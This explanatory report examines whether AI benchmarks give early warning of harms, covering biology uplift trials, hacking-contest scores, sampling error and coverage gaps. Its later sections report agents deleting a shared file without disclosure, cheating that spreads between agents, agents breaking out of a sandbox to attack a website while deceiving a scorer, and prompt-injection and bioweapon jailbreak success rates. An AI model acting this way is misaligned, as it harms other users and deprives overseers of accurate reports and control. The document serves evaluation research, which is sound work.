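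Only ten people took the written tests, each alternating between working with and without models. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models, so a typical novice might have benefited less from using them. The comparison with experts may also have favoured the novices, because they had ample time for each problem.

Models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice as much as novices with models. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online, and the team stopped using it early.

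About 90% of the participants who had access to models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards barely work. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because test writers try to leave out the most hazardous material, and a good safeguard should let harmless questions through.

### Novices with a model, in a laboratory

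The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the web and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the web only. The models' safety filters were switched off.

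For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours each weekday. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks followed the general process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Most staff did not know who had used a model. The team registered its main measure of success in advance, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus.

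Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without. They expected models to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated the rate in both groups.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models doubled the odds of success, about 12% of people with models would finish instead of 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect that effect only about 36% of the time. The main result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or a small disadvantage.

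Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. Among people with models, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. They pooled the results and estimate that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a measure fixed in advance.

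The two studies used many of the same models. With those models, novices' scores on the virology test rose more than fivefold, but the best estimate for a laboratory task is an increase of about 40%.

Novices often couldn't tell when a model was wrong. For the DNA task, people with models placed their first orders sooner. They were no more likely to order the right things, because models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some of the necessary skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the people with models never showed a model a picture. An exam question avoids most of these difficulties because an expert has already described the problem in the right technical terms.

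The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one continuous process. But a determined group might include a trained biologist, and people who used models every day might learn to get more out of them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

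Trials are also slow. The participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, after companies had released stronger models. A developer can have an exam score on the day it finishes training a model, which is early enough to act on, but the score gives little evidence about physical work, which trials measure better.

No one has measured how far in advance biology tests warn of an attack, because that would require an attack to happen. If none occurs, the safeguards may have worked, other obstacles may have been enough to prevent one, or the warning may have been false.

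### Hacking contests as a test

In computer security, people can compare the warnings with later events. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 challenges that specialists wrote for professional-level hacking contests. In these contests, known as capture the flag, teams break into a deliberately flawed system to find a secret piece of text. In one challenge, a login page requires a password and several one-time codes. The program's files expose the password, and a programming mistake lets teams bypass the codes.

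Contest results also show how hard each challenge is for humans, measured by the time the first team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Because the benchmark included both easy and very hard challenges, it could record years of progress, unlike the biology questions in WMDP.

In August 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. These scores probably understated the models' ability, because each model had one try and at most 15 steps per challenge. Zhang, Perry and colleagues also split the challenges into smaller questions, as CritPt's makers did, and the best score on those was 47%.

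Scores rose quickly in 2025. Anthropic reported that, with ten attempts at each challenge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February, solved 35.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, solved 76.5%. These figures are not comparable with the 17.5% from 2024, because ten attempts give a model more chances. Contamination may also have raised them, since the organisers had published the challenges with detailed solutions. Even so, a model could solve most professional-level challenges about a year before AI-assisted attacks rose noticeably.

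### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors reported attacks by AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) in The Record. The agency did not quantify the rise, and people may also have become better at recognising such attacks.

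How much warning there was depends on what counts as the warning:

| Possible warning | Date | Time before September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench appears, and the best model solves 17.5% | August 2024 | About 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 76.5% with ten attempts | September 2025 | About 12 months |
| Five Eyes intelligence alliance issues an alert | June 2026 | About 3 months |

Twelve months is the most reasonable of these estimates of how much warning the benchmark gave. A score of 17.5% in 2024 showed that models had some skill, but anyone who raised the alarm then would have waited two years for the event. The estimate relies on hindsight because, as with FrontierMath, nobody set a warning score in advance. One case also can't show whether the next rise in scores will come a year before the next kind of attack.

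The Five Eyes, an alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued its alert after the benchmark scores came out, but the alert was easier to act on. The alliance wrote of AI's effect on cyberattack and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials also pointed to the surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing. A count of real flaws is more closely tied to harm than a score on contest puzzles, but it comes later.

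Records of actual attacks were slower still. As of 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported an increase that had begun in September. Both statements may be true, since the attacks used old weaknesses rather than newly found ones. But anyone who waited for official confirmation would have learned of the rise more than two months after it began. This delay is the weakness of incident records that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

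### Did the tests foresee the right kind of attack?

Cybench's hardest challenges require an insight that takes experts hours to reach, so the benchmark seems suited to warning of an AI that finds subtle flaws nobody else has noticed. But the attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited only known weaknesses. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the tools that the AI agents used gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. People had combined software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

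A success rate on hard puzzles largely misses this, because the number of break-ins also depends on how many attempts an attacker can afford. If an attacker has a budget $b$, each attempt costs $c$ and a share $p$ of attempts succeed, then:

$$\text{expected break-ins} = \frac{b}{c} \times p$$

Suppose a human attacker spends $100 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, so $10,000 yields two break-ins. With the same budget, an AI agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time would achieve 100. A test that measures only success rates would make the agent look half as dangerous as the person. Zhang, Perry and colleagues recorded how much time and text each model used, but their main results are success rates.

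Researchers had described this danger, even though their benchmark scores did not capture it. In the 2024 WMDP paper, Li and colleagues wrote that AI might make cyberattacks easier for novices and so increase the attacks' scale and frequency. They added that people with much less skill can use an attack once someone has packaged it into a ready-made tool. Their questions covered some well-known tools of this kind. The paper's written analysis was therefore a better guide to the form of the attacks than models' scores on the benchmark.

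The NCSC's own forecast was also close. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The rise had begun by then, so the forecast was partly a description of current events.

Tests of more advanced attacks may still give early warning. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on 1 December, after two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test was a practice network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted flaws. The models had to find their own way in, which is closer to a real attack than a contest puzzle is. The NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the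 internet and to fix flaws within hours. The test result led directly to this advice, but it came too late to warn of the attacks that began in September.

### Dangerous knowledge or general ability?

If scores on dangerous subjects rise along with scores on everything else, a general exam might give much the same warning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the two are correlated. The paper is mainly about a different problem, which it calls safetywashing. A company could train a more capable model and advertise its higher score on a so-called safety benchmark as progress on safety.

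They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU, and put them in a table $B$, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. After converting every column to the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the set of weights, $PC_1$, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Each model then gets a single number:

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

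This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the general scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this number and compared that ranking with the one from each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and one near zero means they are unrelated.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 78% for GPQA, which some researchers had used in work on supervising very capable AI. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some safety measures were more independent, such as the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam also uses, which had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy.

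Scores on WMDP tracked general ability more closely than scores on TruthfulQA or GPQA did. More capable models correctly answered more of its questions about dangerous material, with correlations of 87.5% for biology, 86% for computer security and 81% for chemistry. Ren and colleagues still judged that WMDP was not prone to safetywashing, because a more capable model looks less safe on it, so a company can't use it to present greater ability as greater safety. This reasoning is sound, although several of the researchers had helped to create WMDP.

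The correlations suggest that a test like WMDP adds little to what a general exam shows about when models acquire dangerous knowledge. But the 26 models ranged from very small to fairly large, and scores on any two knowledge tests will correlate across such different models. The correlation could be weaker among today's leading models, which are much closer in general ability.

WMDP has a clearer advantage in showing whether a safeguard works. Li and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge from Zephyr-7B through unlearning, which adjusts a model so that it performs like a novice on certain subjects. The model's WMDP biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, so a general exam would hardly have shown the change. The method also removed harmless knowledge, and the model's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions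 fell from 52% to 23%. Another unlearned model recovered what it had lost after further training on text about computer security, so the method would not protect a model that anyone can download and retrain.

Later work, such as PropensityBench, suggests that general ability is much less closely linked to how models behave than to what they know. Ren and colleagues had found a stronger link for one undesirable behaviour, with more capable models more likely to repeat the answer that a user seemed to want.

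## What can a small set of questions leave uncovered?

Tests of dangerous abilities are often small. Cybench has 40 challenges, and Beam answered only 107 virology questions. A small test can mislead its users through sampling error, because the result depends partly on which questions happen to be included. This error tends to shrink as the test grows. A small test can also have a coverage gap, meaning that no question tests some ability, subject or behaviour that matters for the conclusion, and this gap can remain however many questions are added.

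### Sampling error

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error in each direction. A score of 40% on the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam has a margin of about two points. The exam covers more than 100 subjects, including classical ballet and chess. If 100 subjects shared the questions equally, each would have 25, and the margin for a single subject would be about 19 points. A model that got 40% of the ballet questions right might have a true score of 21% or 59%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

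The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems in TheoPhysEval, for which the formula gives a range of 94% to 102%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. An exact method gives a range of about 89% to 99.9%. The lower limit is the true success rate at which a model would solve 49 or more problems only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would solve 49 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

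All such margins assume that the questions are a random sample from an endless, unseen "super-population" of questions (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Humanity's Last Exam is not a random sample of what experts could ask, because volunteers chose their own topics and the organisers kept only questions that models had failed. The two-point margin therefore describes how much the score might change if the organisers repeated the process with similar people, but it doesn't cover questions that different people would have written.

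Asking a model each question several times makes its score more precise, but only up to a point, because the score still depends on which questions happen to be in the test. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On a test of 25 such questions, unlimited repeats would shrink the margin of error from about 20 percentage points to 11.

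Comparisons between two models can be more precise than either score, provided that both models answer the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a difficult set lowers both scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between models A and B's results on individual questions, the standard error of the difference is:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

Suppose model A scores 40% and model B scores 42.5% on 2,500 questions. Their margins of error overlap, so the exam's leaderboard would count them as tied. If their results on individual questions are uncorrelated, the margin of error on the 2.5-point difference is 2.7 points, and B's lead could be luck. If the correlation is 0.5, the margin falls to 1.9 points, and B is probably better.

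### Related questions

The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong, so these questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller measured how much this matters for three benchmarks by calculating the standard error with and without adjusting for related questions.

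Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, an adjusted error twice as large means that the test is only as precise as one with a quarter as many independent questions. That smaller number is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{(SE_{\text{adjusted}} / SE_{\text{unadjusted}})^2}$$

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups of related questions | Adjusted error ÷ unadjusted error | Effective sample size |
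|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |

MGSM has as many questions as Humanity's Last Exam, but they are 250 problems, each in ten languages, so it is only about as precise as a test of 710 unrelated problems. The prompt variants in Humanity's First Exam and the checkpoints in CritPt may also add less precision than the same number of unrelated questions would.

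In Humanity's Last Exam, questions are related more loosely, because some share a writer. Nearly 1,000 people contributed an average of two or three questions each, but some wrote many more than others. A person who writes 30 questions may return to the same favourite theorem or kind of trick. The published margins of error seem to be calculated without accounting for this. GPT-5's score of 25.3% has a margin of 1.7 percentage points, which is what the standard formula gives for 2,500 independent questions.

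### Skills that no question reaches

Now suppose that a risk depends on 200 skills and that each question tests one of them, chosen at random. The share of skills that $n$ questions reach is, on average:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^n$$

Fifty questions reach about 22% of the skills, and 500 reach about 92%. With 2,500 questions, the test would almost certainly reach them all.

Question writers favor some skills over others. If half of the skills attracted 90% of the questions, 500 questions would cover only about 69% of the skills. A test of any size would miss a skill that no writer thought of.

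The margin of error doesn't measure how many of the relevant skills the questions test. A score of 60% on 500 questions has a margin of about four points, whether those questions test 92% of the relevant skills or 20%. Even when a skill is tested, a single question is weak evidence of whether the model has it, because the model may have guessed the answer or misread the question.

A gap in a benchmark's questions can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Scores on the virology questions overstated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Cybench's success rates did not reflect how easily an attacker could try again.

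### The balance of subjects in Humanity's Last Exam

The table shows the share of the exam's questions in each of eight subject groups, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The last two columns are derived from those shares.

| Subject group | Share of questions | Approximate number | Margin of error at 40% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 | ±3 points |
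| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 | ±6 |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 | ±6 |
| Physics | 9% | 225 | ±6 |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 | ±6 |
| Other | 9% | 225 | ±6 |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 | ±7 |
| Engineering | 4% | 100 | ±10 |

A model that improves by ten points in mathematics alone gains about four points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds less than half a point. Phan and colleagues emphasised mathematics to test reasoning that applies in many subjects. The imbalance would hardly matter if mathematical reasoning carried over completely to other subjects.

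The exam's early results suggest that strength in mathematics carries over only partly to other subjects. On the text-only questions, o3-mini's strength in mathematics extended to physics, where it scored 15.3%, but not to the humanities and social science, where it did worse than o1. If each of the eight groups counted equally, o3-mini's overall lead over o1 would fall from 5.6 points to 2.2. Neither weighting is correct for every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model can help with mathematics should prefer the exam's own weighting, but someone who wants a measure of broad academic knowledge might not.

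Scores for the smaller groups can also be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.5% in engineering, three times o1's 4.8%. All the text-only engineering scores are consistent with a total of 62 questions, in which case DeepSeek-R1 got nine right and o1 got three.

### Questions that the rules kept out

Some gaps come from the exam's rules, so more questions under the same rules would not fill them. For example, the rules ban questions about weapons and virology. Reviewers also had to reject any question about what is morally right, and requests such as "Give a proof of" or "Explain why".

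Questions had to be in English, even if they were about Biblical Hebrew. Reviewers asked for translations of any written in another language. The exam therefore can't show whether a model that answers medical questions well in English does worse in Hindi.

Phan and colleagues also told second-round reviewers to put questions that required long calculations or running code in a low category, because the models being tested had no tools for this, which made the questions artificially hard. That was fair to the models of 2024, but models now do much of their work by writing and running code, and the exam has few questions designed to test that.

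The contributors' backgrounds also limit what the exam covers. Most contributors were academics. Their affiliations, which seem to be listed from most to least common, start with independent researchers, followed by Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, Cambridge and Oxford. Some hospitals, companies and a high school appear further down. Academics are good at writing questions about what academics know, but they are less likely to think of what a laboratory technician does when a machine gives odd readings, or how a fraudster wins a victim's trust.

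### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

A broader exam would still miss much of how a model behaves. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks. It includes a test of reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which an AI agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the job properly.

The test gives an agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, set in 11 simulated workplaces or other environments. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over the scenarios. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

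| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Ability scores would not have revealed these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon scored only a point apart on the easy tasks in Humanity's First Exam, but Neon's cheating rate was ten times Astra's. A model answering the question about hummingbird tendons has no chance to delete a file or inconvenience a colleague, so its answer can't show whether it would.

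How a model does on one behaviour is also a poor guide to how it does on another. The tracker includes a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The newest Gemini models were worse at avoiding cheating than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the best at resisting these attacks. By contrast, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time when they had 15 attempts.

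The number of attempts also matters for safeguards against misuse. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. Real attempts are not independent, but a rate per attempt still understates the danger from anyone who keeps trying.

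### A small test of cheating

Like other small tests, the cheating test leaves the order of models with similar scores uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost includes Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, however, is far too large to be luck.

Repeated runs can't make up for having few scenarios. Suppose a model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its score is 4%, and it would still be 4% after a thousand runs of each. But the model might cheat in none of another 25 scenarios, or in several. If the scenarios were a random sample, one in 25 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. A model that never cheated in any of the 25 might still cheat in up to about 11% of similar scenarios, since:

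$$(1 - 0.11)^{25} \approx 0.05$$

The 25 scenarios share 11 environments, so some are probably related, which would widen these ranges further.

Efroni (2026) also warns, in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. Efroni plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but it may still leave out shortcuts that an agent invents itself.

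A test of agents working alone would also miss cheating that spreads from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

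A developer who tested one such agent by itself might reasonably estimate that it cheats 2% of the time. Even a precise estimate could be wrong for an agent in a team. Something similar had already happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a computer security test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

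Cheating is only one kind of misbehaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, sorts 3,607 public complaints about AI agents into categories, and a complaint can belong to more than one. Only 6.0% involve reward hacking, compared with 43.4% for overeagerness and 17.2% for destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them. Users are also more likely to notice a deleted folder than a successful cheat. Gray Swan defines reward hacking more broadly, and its example of the deleted file would probably count as a destructive action in these categories. Its test therefore covers more than 6% of the complaints, but probably far from all of them.

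### New questions and risk maps

Replacing questions regularly, as HLE-Rolling does for Humanity's Last Exam, helps with saturation and wrong answer keys. It fills coverage gaps only if the new questions come from different people or follow different rules. Phan and colleagues list about 70 contributors to HLE-Rolling, and a fifth of them are at two American universities, Carnegie Mellon and Dartmouth. A skill that doesn't occur to academics like these won't appear in the new questions either.

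To build a risk map, researchers list the steps that lead to a harm and the skills each step requires, then assign questions to every step. WMDP took roughly this approach, describing the stages of an attack before any questions were written. In a small test, this covers many more skills than choosing topics at random. If there are 200 skills, 200 questions chosen at random cover about 63% of them, while assigning one question to each skill covers them all.

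A map also makes it possible to report a score for each step, which can change the conclusion. Suppose a harm requires five steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and 10% of the time at the other. Its average is 74%, which sounds alarming. If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of completing all five is:

$$0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 6.6\%$$

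The weak step is also the one for the developer to watch. If a new model raised the success rate on that step from 10% to 50%, the average would rise by only eight points, but the chance of completing the whole sequence would rise fivefold, to 33%.

The tracker's nine risk areas are a start on such a map. Four are catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and the rest include security and data protection. A list of areas is less useful than a list of steps, because a company can have a benchmark in every area and still miss the step that prevents a harm. Gray Swan and Nvidia are adding 12 benchmarks to fill gaps in existing safety tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

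A map of the steps to a biological weapon can contain only the routes its makers think of, and a real attacker may find another. Publishing a detailed map would also help attackers. Developers could keep it private, but then outsiders couldn't check what it leaves out.

### Ability scales

Researchers can try to predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes doing this with 18 scales, each with written criteria. They rate how much a question demands abilities such as logical reasoning and kinds of knowledge such as natural science. The question about hummingbird tendons would presumably rate high on knowledge of natural science and very low on quantitative reasoning.

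A model's results on many rated questions then yield a profile of its abilities on the same scales. For a single scale, a simple way to make a prediction would be:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a - d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the model's ability, $d$ is the question's demand, and $k$ controls how sharply success falls as demand rises. With $k = 1.5$, a model with an ability of 4 would correctly answer about 82% of questions with a demand of 3, but only 18% of those with a demand of 5. The actual method uses a program called an assessor that combines the demand levels with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The paper reports that the assessor's predictions are accurate even for new tasks and benchmarks.

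Rating questions by the abilities they demand has two advantages over a single exam score. The ratings do not depend on which models exist, so they stay the same as models improve, whereas the set of questions that a model filter classes as hard changes every few months. The ratings can also expose a coverage gap before any model is tested. For example, a benchmark's makers can see that it has hundreds of questions with high demands for logical reasoning but none that demand much understanding of other people.

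*Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose a small subset of a benchmark's questions, so that testing takes less computing power. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, which makes it practical to rate thousands of questions. However, GPT-4o could answer very few of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It may correctly rate a question as requiring advanced algebra without being able to solve it, but its ratings are probably least reliable for the hardest questions, which matter most for early warning.

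The scales also have gaps. The 16 in *Scales++* include spatial reasoning, verbal expression and a model's awareness of what it doesn't know. None measures whether an agent will cheat, so the resulting ability profile can't predict it. A scale for cheating would also need to account for the agent's surroundings, because the agents in Vaid's experiments behaved very differently depending on what their teammates had done.
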